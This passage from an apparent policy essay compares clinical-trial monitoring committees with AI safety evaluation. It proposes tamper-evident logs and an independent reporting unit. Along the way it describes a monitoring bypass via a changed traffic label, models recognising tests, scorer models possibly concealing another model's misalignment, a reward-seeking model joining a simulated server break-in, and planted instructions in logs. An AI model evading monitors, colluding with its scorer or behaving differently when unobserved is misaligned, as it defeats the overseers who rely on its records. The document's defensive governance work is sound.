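In the table, only the analysis centre has no counterpart in AI evaluation. Embedded assessors who can read logs do some of its work, but so far they have written occasional studies, not the report that each release depends on. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) proposes a team that would check a company's risk controls and report directly to the board. Such a team could check whether the reports given to the review body were complete, but someone else would still write them.

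*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) proposes an arrangement close to the trial's split between producing and judging results. For models that a company uses internally, a deployment team would report to a separate, higher-level board, which would make the final decision. The board could consist of outside experts. The company would appoint them, but a trial's sponsor also generally picks and pays the committee. The weakness is that the board, though independent, would rely on the deployment team's report for its evidence.

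*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found board-level oversight of risk at only three of 12 companies, and judged that in most cases the chief executive kept substantial discretion over whether to go ahead.

A trial's committee also has a strong regulator to back it up. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), drug developers must follow a testing protocol agreed with the FDA, which has legal powers to see trial results and patient data. If the committee misses a problem, the FDA may still catch it before the drug goes on sale, but an AI review body may be the final check.

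An AI review body also has more use for individual records than most monitoring committees do. Diabetics have more heart attacks than most people, so one heart attack in a trial of a diabetes drug reveals almost nothing about the drug, and the committee has to compare the numbers in each group. FDA therefore says that simple lists of adverse events are rarely useful to a committee. But a single log can be enough to show that a model broke into another company's server.

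### What other writers have compared

Writers who compare AI with medicine have mostly looked at the FDA, and few seem to have considered monitoring committees. *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies* (mxschons, 2024), by a physician who has worked on clinical trials, compares the two industries role by role. It pairs the sponsor with the AI lab, and the specialised firms that evaluate drugs early on with METR. Its AI entry for data and safety monitoring boards, another name for monitoring committees, is "Not a standard".

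mxschons argues that drug development is safer because so many parties take part. Contractors oversee the testing, doctors recruit the patients and pharmacists handle the product, and each can face legal penalties for doing the job badly. AI companies do most of this themselves. Coordinating more people would slow them down, which mxschons thinks is a price worth paying.

The article also calls for AI tests as large as drug trials. Suppose a developer claims that fewer than one in 1,000 groups with a million dollars each could get dangerous help from its model. If the true rate were exactly one in 1,000, the chance of 3,000 groups all failing would be about 5%, so that result would support the claim with 95% confidence. The test would cost about $3 billion. A team of three to ten experts, which mxschons says is typical, can't support a claim like that. Test size is a separate issue from who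 reports the results, but the two are connected because a conclusion based on a handful of attempts depends heavily on what happened in each one, which gives a reviewer more reason to read them.

mxschons also sees where the comparison fails. Trials are designed to find out whether a drug harms the people who take it, not whether someone could use it against others, and many AI experts worry more about the second kind of harm. For protection against misuse, the article says, the AI industry has to look elsewhere.

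Another difference is that a drug can't recognise that it is in a trial, whereas GPT-6 Astra sometimes mentions in its reasoning that it is being tested. Judges who received that reasoning unfiltered would see the remark, but they wouldn't learn how the model behaves when it thinks nobody is testing it.

### Developers need to see the failures

If a model lies to users in a test, the people training it need to read the conversations, preferably the same day. Withholding those conversations from them, as interim results are withheld from a trial's sponsor, would make the model less safe.

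FDA accepts that some sponsors will see results during a trial. It says a sponsor may need to take a more active part in monitoring unblinded safety data when a treatment is likely to be severely toxic. Sponsors also see the results of many early trials as they accumulate, but FDA thinks an independent committee could still help if the investigator also makes the product and so has strong financial or intellectual incentives. Because the sponsor already sees the results in such a trial, the reason for the committee is the investigator's stake in them. An AI developer testing its own model has the same kind of stake.

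Without secrecy, a launch team can often tell at a glance which logs are bad for its model, whereas the sponsor of a blinded trial can't tell which records are bad for its drug. An AI developer therefore needs a stricter route for its logs than a sponsor needs for its records. If the logs pass through the launch team at all, someone else has to be able to check that none are missing.

Engineers who have seen a failed test may train the model to pass it. A better score then shows only that the model has learned that test, so reviewers need the results from before and after the fix. It may also be worth hiding a few tests from the engineers, which is one use of secrecy that carries over from clinical trials.

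### Only the testers understand the results

A separate route for sending logs to the judges does little good if the judges can't interpret them. The staff who built a hacking test know which tools tend to crash and which prompts make a model give up, but a panel of executives may not.

Trials have the same difficulty, which is why statisticians argued for so long about using outsiders. The FDA warns that too narrow a definition of independence can exclude the most knowledgeable researchers. *Enhancing Trial Integrity by Protecting the Independence of Data Monitoring Committees* (Fleming, Hennekens and colleagues, 2014) describes a trial in which an inexperienced reporting statistician made the open report by copying the format of the closed one and shuffling the patients' treatment groups at random. Some committee members mistook it for the closed report, and everyone at the open session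 saw pooled results for all the main outcomes. Good people are also hard to find, and *Factors influencing the statistical planning, design, conduct, analysis and reporting of trials* cites reports of too little money and too few experienced statisticians to serve on committees.

In a clinical trial, insiders may explain the evidence but not select it. In FDA's example, a sponsor's staff point out that some data may be unreliable because they were unexpectedly difficult to collect. An AI tester could likewise explain that a tool crashed in 25 of 100 runs, and the reviewers would have both the explanation and the runs. Brundage and colleagues want outside auditors of AI companies to work on similar terms, where the company could correct factual errors but not unduly influence the conclusions.

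Outsiders are also better at judging evaluations than the objection suggests. UK AISI found thousands of refusals in the logs of models it hadn't built, and Kirgis and colleagues found that half the tasks in a well-known test were faulty. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists "confirmation" among the main uses of outside assessment, in which outsiders check how a developer ran its own assessments and whether the evidence supports its conclusions. This use assumes that people other than the developer's staff can follow the work.

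The shortage of such people is a more serious problem. Fleming and colleagues suggest putting two biostatisticians on some committees, one experienced and one learning. AI companies could copy that, but it wouldn't produce many experts by the next release.

### AI tests have no single endpoint

The sponsor of a trial usually fixes one primary outcome in advance, but AI safety reviewers may have to weigh dozens of tests, some of them new, to reach an overall judgement. The AI Now Institute (2024), in a comparison with drug regulation, points out that there is no consensus on what counts as efficacy for AI. It is therefore unclear which tables an analysis centre would produce.

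Trials are less mechanical than this suggests. Monitoring committees use guidelines and try to reach consensus. Fleming and colleagues list some common "myths" about them, including that they follow stopping rules, that they vote, and that the content of their reports is rigidly fixed in advance. Ellenberg says that what counts as definitive evidence is "inherently subjective". Because nobody can predict every side effect, the FDA wants the committee to see summaries of all adverse events in each group, not only those the sponsor worried about beforehand.

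A looser standard also gives whoever writes a summary more choices, which strengthens the case for letting reviewers see the material behind it. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) studied how the software around a model affects its measured safety. It repeated its main analysis in 18 ways, varying which benchmarks and models to include and how to treat answers that the scoring software couldn't read. It found that the choice of scoring method could create or reverse an apparent effect on safety. In a clinical trial, a plan written in advance limits such choices. The paper calls such plans "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation.

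Without a plan, gaps are harder to notice even when evidence arrives unfiltered, and unfiltered evidence can also cause false alarms. The FDA warns committees that if they compare enough kinds of adverse event, some will differ between the groups by chance. Similarly, someone who searches thousands of logs for anything odd will surely find something, and needs to know how many logs the search covered.

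Even without fixing every test in advance, developers could still adopt the trial practice of disclosing changes made to an analysis after seeing the data. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which covers experiments that give some people access to AI and withhold it from others, tells researchers not to change the primary outcome after seeing the data or, if they must, to report both the original and modified analyses. The same rule would suit a safety team that changes its mind about how to count crashed runs.

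### Releases come too quickly

Trials often run for years, and their committees wait a long time for data. Fleming and colleagues recommend that a committee's report be complete up to a date six to nine weeks before the meeting, with the database locked two to three weeks before it. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than 11 weeks after GPT-6 Astra. If a nine-week review had started the day GPT-6 Astra came out, the committee would have met 12 days before the release of GPT-6.2 Astra.

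Much of the delay in a trial comes from following up patients and getting complete records from hospitals. An evaluation log is ready when the run ends, so a developer could deliver it to reviewers the same day. Reading it takes longer. SecureBio's first findings on GPT-6.2 Astra took four days, and METR's study of Anthropic's research took eleven weeks. A fast release schedule therefore doesn't justify withholding logs from reviewers, though it limits what they can do with them.

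For short trials with serious safety concerns, FDA suggests that the sponsor can build in pauses so that the committee reviews the data before another group of patients enrols. AI companies that give a model to their employees before the public could pause between those two steps. For drugs that only relieve symptoms, whose trials may last a few days or months, FDA suggests that one expert group could oversee all the studies of a product at every stage. It adds that outside advisers may spot some problems more readily than internal ones because they are less committed to the existing plan. For a developer that releases several models a year, a standing group like this would work better than a new committee for each model.

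AI systems also change so quickly that a review soon goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks as the company adjusts its model or the surrounding software. They want auditors to state the conditions under which their findings hold, and the findings to lapse automatically when those conditions change.

### Logs hold secrets and hazards

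Drug companies have trade secrets too, yet they give the FDA what the AI Now Institute calls "troves of internal documentation", which the agency reformats for the public. Brundage and colleagues note that companies in general already share sensitive information with financial auditors, possible buyers and the security firms they hire to test their defences. Trade secrets therefore justify careful contracts, but they don't justify withholding logs from reviewers.

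Hazardous material, such as the log of a biological-weapons test, is harder to handle because it could leak. That risk weakens the case for sending the log to an outside analysis centre, but it is little reason to keep it from the company's own review body. For the most dangerous tests, an internal team that reports to the board may be a reasonable substitute for the outside centre.

Outsiders could also read the logs on site. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing certain information on site to only some members of an audit team, under a strict confidentiality agreement. For material too sensitive even for that, they suggest having an AI system summarise or analyse it. But the outsiders would then be relying on a summary again, and they would need to know who had instructed the AI and whether it had been given all the material.

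The blog post *model evals for dangerous capabilities* suggests that companies share dangerous tests privately with governments, other labs and outside evaluators, and perhaps publish a small "semirandom" subset with transcripts. Choosing examples partly at random is a good idea for private reviews too, since METR couldn't tell how typical Anthropic's hand-picked examples were.

Assessors need some secrecy of their own. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that people find it hard to trust an evaluation if the evaluators lack adequate privacy. An assessor who searches a developer's logs on the developer's own computers may reveal every question to the company. A trial's committee avoids this problem by putting its questions to the analysis centre.

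## What would an equivalent firewall look like?

A workable firewall would save every evaluation log automatically, and a separate unit would report on the logs to the review body. The launch team could read the logs and comment on the report, but it couldn't change either. No AI developer appears to have built the whole system, though most of the parts exist somewhere.

| Step | Who does it | What the launch team can do |
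|---|---|---|
| Analysis plan | Testers draft it and the review body approves it | Suggest changes before testing starts |
| Logs | Software saves them as the tests run | Read them |
| Analysis | The reporting unit | Explain how the tests work |
| Report | The reporting unit sends it straight to the review body | Read it when the review body does |
| Comments | The launch team | Write whatever it likes in a separate document |
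| Checking | Reviewers open any log they want | Answer their questions |

### A plan before the tests

The plan would list the tests, the model version, the settings and the number of attempts at each task. It would also set the score that raises an alarm and the rules for counting crashes, refusals and cheating. In the example of the 100 hacking runs, requiring testers to repeat any run in which the tools crashed would have prevented the argument over whether the score was 30% or 40%.

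Brundage and colleagues recommend registering an audit's questions, measures and criteria for success before it produces any results, so that nobody can adjust them to fit early findings. The staff who built the tests should draft this plan, since they know how the tests go wrong. The reporting unit would then check the plan for gaps.

Anthropic found that its tests changed too often for its board to approve them in advance, which is a good reason to keep the plan short and easy to amend. Much of it could carry over from one model to the next, and staff who hadn't yet seen results could change anything by adding a dated note. Once they had seen results, they could still change the analysis, but the report would have to give the figures from both the planned and the changed versions. They could also run extra tests, which the report would mark as unplanned. Reviewers would know which results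 to expect and could notice if one was missing.

### Logs that nobody can quietly change

The testing software would write each log straight to a storage system that the launch team can read but not edit. Neither the testers nor the model under test would have permission to delete anything. If someone corrected a score, the storage system would keep the old one as well.

A common way to expose tampering is to compute a hash for each log, a short string of characters that changes completely if even one word of the log changes. If the software computes each hash from the log's contents and the previous log's hash, altering an old log changes every later hash. The reporting unit can detect this by keeping its own copy of the latest hash.

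Brundage and colleagues include tamper-evident logging across a company's whole infrastructure only at their highest level of assurance, which they thought might be feasible in late 2027 at the earliest. Protecting evaluation logs alone should be a much smaller job.

Hashes can't reveal a run that nobody logged. The system could number every run before it starts, so that a number without a log stands out. The unit could also compare the store with records of computing use, a check that Brundage and colleagues call compute accounting. If the test machines had been busy long enough to do 130 runs and the store held logs for only 100, somebody would have to explain the difference.

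Logs can also go missing by accident. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat some of the systems that monitor its AI agents. Charnock and colleagues describe one of the flaws, which was that the monitoring covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Changing a single setting altered the label, so the traffic bypassed the monitoring. An evaluation store that relied on labels could lose logs in the same way. Recording every request that reaches the model and sorting the records afterwards would be safer.

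Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company withholds information without a good reason. Reviewers could treat missing logs similarly, which would give testers a reason to keep them. If ten of the 70 failed hacking runs had no logs, the report would give both the recorded score of 30% and the 40% the model would have scored if it had succeeded in all ten.

### A reporting unit with its own access

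The unit's staff would have their own accounts on the store, so they would never have to ask the launch team for a file. European Central Bank inspectors already have read-only access to the relevant systems of the banks they inspect.

Depending on the company for files slows investigators down. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in but spent six. Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators had to ask for a more complete set of transcripts. They also couldn't query the model involved or get the relevant infrastructure data directly.

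Companies planning a merger sometimes use a "clean team", whose members see confidential information but stay out of decisions where that information would create a conflict of interest. Similarly, the unit's staff would have no part in training the model or scheduling its release, and nobody responsible for the release would decide their pay or promotion.

The unit's report would start with the planned results, followed by any changes to the plan and anything odd in the logs. It would give the number of attempts and crashes, link each claim to the runs behind it, and record how many logs people had read and how many only software had read. The unit would also repeat a sample of the tests to check that the testers had run them as described. Like the statistical centre in a trial, it would leave the decision about release to the judges.

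The launch team would receive the finished report at the same time as the review body and might have two days to reply. If the reply identified a factual error, the unit would issue a correction and keep the original. Brundage and colleagues want a company's objections to stay in the audit record, so readers can see how the auditors dealt with them.

In the hacking example, a tester might reply that the crashes came from a known fault, which the team has since fixed. Reviewers would want to know that. But if the tester had written the report, they might have decided a known fault wasn't worth mentioning.

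Reviewers could open any log without giving a reason. Busy executives may never open one, so the unit could attach 20 randomly chosen logs to each report, perhaps half of them from failed runs. Reviewers would read any dangerous logs in a secure room.

If the unit found something alarming during testing, it would tell the review body immediately. If the review body did nothing, the unit could go to the board, as Charnock and colleagues recommend for outside assessors with serious or unresolved concerns.

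### How many logs does someone have to read?

Suppose a model does something alarming in a fraction p of its runs, and a reader picks n logs at random. The chance that none of them contains the behaviour is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, that figure must be no more than 0.05, so

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For a behaviour that occurs in one run in 1,000, this is 2.9957 divided by 0.0010005, or 2,994.2, so the reader needs 2,995 logs. Dividing three by the rate gives a quick approximation.

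The reading times below assume logs of 10,000 words, a reading speed of 250 words a minute and a 40-hour week.

| How often the behaviour occurs | Logs needed for a 95% chance | Time for one person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 run in 10 | 29 | Half a week |
| 1 run in 100 | 299 | 5 weeks |
| 1 run in 1,000 | 2,995 | About a year |
| 1 run in 10,000 | 29,956 | About ten years |

Finding common problems therefore takes little reading. The tools crashed in 25 of the 70 failed hacking runs, so someone who read seven of those 70, chosen at random, would have a 96% chance of finding a crash.

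A reader who finds no instance of a behaviour in 2,995 logs can't conclude that it never happens. If it happened once in 10,000 runs, the reader would have only a 26% chance of seeing it. At that rate, a model that did a million tasks a day would do it about 100 times a day.

The behaviour may also be missing from the logs. Dubois and colleagues' hacking test had 400 runs, and a behaviour with a rate of one in 1,000 has only a 33% chance of appearing in any of them. To find something that rare, a developer has to run more tests rather than read the existing logs more carefully.

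Someone who knows where to look can read far fewer logs. Suppose the behaviour occurs only in one test, which makes up 1% of the logs, and in one run in ten of that test. The overall rate is still one in 1,000, but someone who reads 29 logs chosen at random from that test has a 95% chance of finding it. The unit therefore needs people who understand the tests. It should also read some logs chosen at random from the other tests, in case those people are looking in the wrong place.

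### AI as a reader

AI can read every log, but people then have to deal with its mistakes. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 logs contain the behaviour. An AI that catches 80% of real cases and wrongly flags 1% of harmless logs would flag 80 real cases and 999 harmless logs. People would have to check 1,079 logs, of which only about 7% would be real cases. That is still much better than reading all 100,000, especially if the AI points to the suspicious passage.

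The 20 cases the software missed are harder to find. A person would have to read nearly 14,000 of the unflagged logs to have a 95% chance of finding even one. It would take less work to plant some logs containing known misbehaviour and count how many the software catches, though this tests it only on misbehaviour that somebody has thought of.

The Hugging Face break-in involved so much material that expert investigators at METR and Redwood had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which Charnock and colleagues describe as often unreliable.

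Using a reader closely related to the model under test adds another risk, because the two may miss the same cases. If two readers each miss 20% of cases independently, only 4% will get past both. Two versions of the same model might miss nearly the same 20%, so the second reading would add very little.

A related reader might also help to hide the misbehaviour. Charnock and colleagues, citing Anthropic, warn of this in training, where developers often use their own models to score other models. The more they do so, the greater the risk that a scorer helps the model it is scoring to conceal misalignment. They also describe an Anthropic model called Hacker-Opus, which had a strong tendency to seek reward. It readily took part in a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack, but Anthropic's automated alignment tests did not detect severe misalignment. This is a good reason not to rely on automated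 tests alone, though it isn't evidence that one model protected another, since such tests can miss things for simpler reasons.

The reporting unit could have a second AI model, made by a different company, read the logs. Sending logs to a competitor would be awkward, so the unit might run a model with downloadable weights on the developer's own machines, even if that model was less capable. The unit should also keep using simple keyword searches, because they can't collude. The model under test wrote much of the log, so the log might include instructions aimed at an AI reader, and the unit's software would have to ignore them.

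### What the firewall would still miss

Brundage and colleagues divide audits of AI companies into four levels of assurance. Higher levels cost more but leave fewer ways to miss a problem. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Length and rough cost | Access to logs | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000 to $600,000 | Mostly their own tests of the model | Differences between a company's documents and its practice, and any deliberate concealment |
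| 2, moderate | Months, $1 million or more | Samples of training and testing logs | Problems in logs they didn't sample, and sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years, several million dollars a year | Detailed logs with cryptographic evidence of where they came from | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs across the company | Entirely new ways of cheating |

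They recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At level 2, auditors should be able to detect cherry-picked evaluation results, the main problem a firewall is meant to prevent.

A firewall inside a company would offer roughly level 2 protection, with a better log store. It would make it hard for a launch team to leave out awkward results, whether through haste or self-interest. It would protect much less against senior executives who had agreed to deceive the reviewers, because they could run a secret test on machines the reporting unit didn't know about.

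### Who should run the reporting unit?

The unit could be part of the company's internal audit department, a paid contractor, a team of embedded assessors or a government body.

| | Internal audit | Paid contractor | Embedded assessors | Government body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Limited, even if it reports to the board | Moderate, but it wants the next contract | Good, if the company can't edit findings or end access at will | Good, though politicians may interfere |
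| Skill | Knows the company's systems | Varies by firm | High, but few people are available | High in a few institutes |
| Speed | Fastest | Fast once it knows the systems | Fast once inside | Probably slowest |
| Secrecy | Logs stay with employees | Depends on contracts and access controls | Outsiders read logs on company machines | Can give staff security clearances |
| Who pays | The company | The company | Donors or the company | Taxpayers or a levy on developers |

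Internal audit is the easiest place to start. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) describes a department that is independent of senior management and usually reports to the board's audit committee. A reporting unit could answer to the board in the same way, but someone else would then need to check the unit's work, since auditors shouldn't audit reports they wrote themselves.

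Brundage and colleagues consider internal audit not independent enough to provide credible assurance on its own. That objection is fair when a company wants to convince the public, but less serious when the aim is to get complete evidence to the company's own reviewers, who can open the logs. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* also presents internal audit as a complement to outside evaluation.

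**A paid contractor** is the closest equivalent to the statistical centre in a clinical trial. Brundage and colleagues point out that paying the same fee whatever the report contains isn't enough of a safeguard, because the contractor may still think that future work depends on good news. Other industries often treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of the firm's fees. There are so few leading AI developers that a specialist firm might struggle to keep each client below that share.

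The company's board could help by choosing the contractor itself and signing a multi-year contract, so that executives couldn't replace the contractor after a bad report. Brundage and colleagues would prefer a payment system that doesn't make auditors financially dependent on the companies they audit, and wanted progress towards one by the end of 2026.

**Embedded assessors** have the advantage of working beside the people who run the tests. Charnock and colleagues, several of whom work at the AI governance research organisation GovAI, set out seven questions that a company and its assessors should settle in advance. Their answers mainly concern the risks of a company's own use of AI, but they adapt well to a unit that reports on evaluation logs.

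| Question | What Charnock and colleagues recommend | How it could apply to a reporting unit |
|---|---|---|
| What can assessors examine? | At least the monitoring of AI agents, their permissions and models' alignment | Every test in the analysis plan, and any others in the store |
| How do they gather information? | From systems, staff and documents, with the same access as comparable employees | From the log store, the testers and the plan |
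| How long do they stay? | Continuously | Through every release |
| When do they investigate? | All the time, with extra work after serious incidents or major changes | Before each decision to use or release a model |
| What terms apply? | Agreed rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | The same, plus the right to read logs without asking |
| What do they publish? | A detailed report at least every three months | A private report for each decision and a regular public one |
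| Where do they take serious concerns? | To a named senior employee, then the board | To the review body, then the board |

Charnock and colleagues point to other industries where inspectors work on site. The US nuclear regulator stations at least two at each power plant, and US slaughterhouses can't operate without a federal inspector present.

Inspectors who stay for years may become friends with the people they inspect, or hope to work for them. Senior US bank examiners therefore have to wait a year before taking a paid job at certain banks they supervised. Charnock and colleagues suggest similar waiting periods for assessors, and rotating them between companies. They accept that this may be difficult with so few experts, so they also suggest that colleagues outside the company review the assessors' findings. Reviewers who don't see the launch team every day may find it easier to object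 to wording that is too generous.

**A government body** doesn't depend on the company for income, and if the law gives it a right to enter, it doesn't depend on the company for access either. Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments alone have enough expertise, capacity and agility to oversee frontier AI. But they think government involvement is probably necessary at their highest level of assurance, partly because auditors may need national security information. A government unit could therefore be especially useful for the most dangerous biological tests.

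Governments would also have to separate producing results from judging them. If the same officials tested a model, wrote the report and decided whether to block the release, they would be judging their own work.

The best arrangement to start with probably combines an internal unit with outside checks. An internal unit that reports to the board could write every report, because releases are frequent and some logs are dangerous. Outsiders with their own access to the same store could then choose some reports at random, rebuild them from the logs and tell the board what was missing. If the outsiders rebuilt one report in four, and the internal unit left something important out of every report, they would have a 90% chance of choosing at least one of the first eight. The internal unit wouldn't know which reports the outsiders would choose, so it would have to be careful with all of them.

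### What the law requires

Existing rules deal mainly with who tests a model or audits a company, and less with who writes the report that the company's own decision-makers read.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI generally requires the companies that sign it to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". They must also give those evaluators "appropriate" access, which the code doesn't define. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access. At the lowest, evaluators can question the model and get minimal information about it. At the higher levels, they can also see some or all of the model's internal workings and get much more information, which can include the company's own test results. An evaluator could meet the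 code's requirement to be qualified and independent without ever comparing the company's internal report with its logs.

California's frontier AI law requires developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of AI, normally every three months. It doesn't require an independent audit. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify* that how the state carries out the law could still affect AI governance elsewhere.

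In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditor checks whether a company has followed its own published safety framework, according to NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026).

Under the Illinois General Assembly's engrossed text, a version of the bill from before it became law, the audits start in 2028. The auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the results. Auditors get all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of whatever the company has published, but the company can require them to read the materials on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. The audit report must describe the information the auditor reviewed and assess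 the company's internal controls.

This could give a firewall legal force. If a company promised in its framework that a separate unit would report to its reviewers directly from the logs, the auditor would have to check that the unit did so. Under the engrossed text, a company that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for later violations. But the company writes the framework, so it could avoid the obligation by leaving the promise out.

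OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have a separate agreement with the White House. They have until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors, and they face January deadlines for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Each company must also set up an internal team to monitor its models' safety (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). An internal team and an outside auditor are the two groups a combined firewall needs. However, the agreement is voluntary and has no penalties for missing a deadline.

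*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals in Congress that would create a federal regulator with the power to block dangerous models. None had become law by early December 2026. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before employees or the public could use them. The MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act would rely on independent verification organisations instead. MONITOR would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, while FRONTIER would set no binding federal safety standards.

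The government evaluators under the SAFE AI Act would be well placed to compare a company's reports with its logs, if their access extended that far. But even if Congress passed the act immediately, most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, until the middle of 2028.
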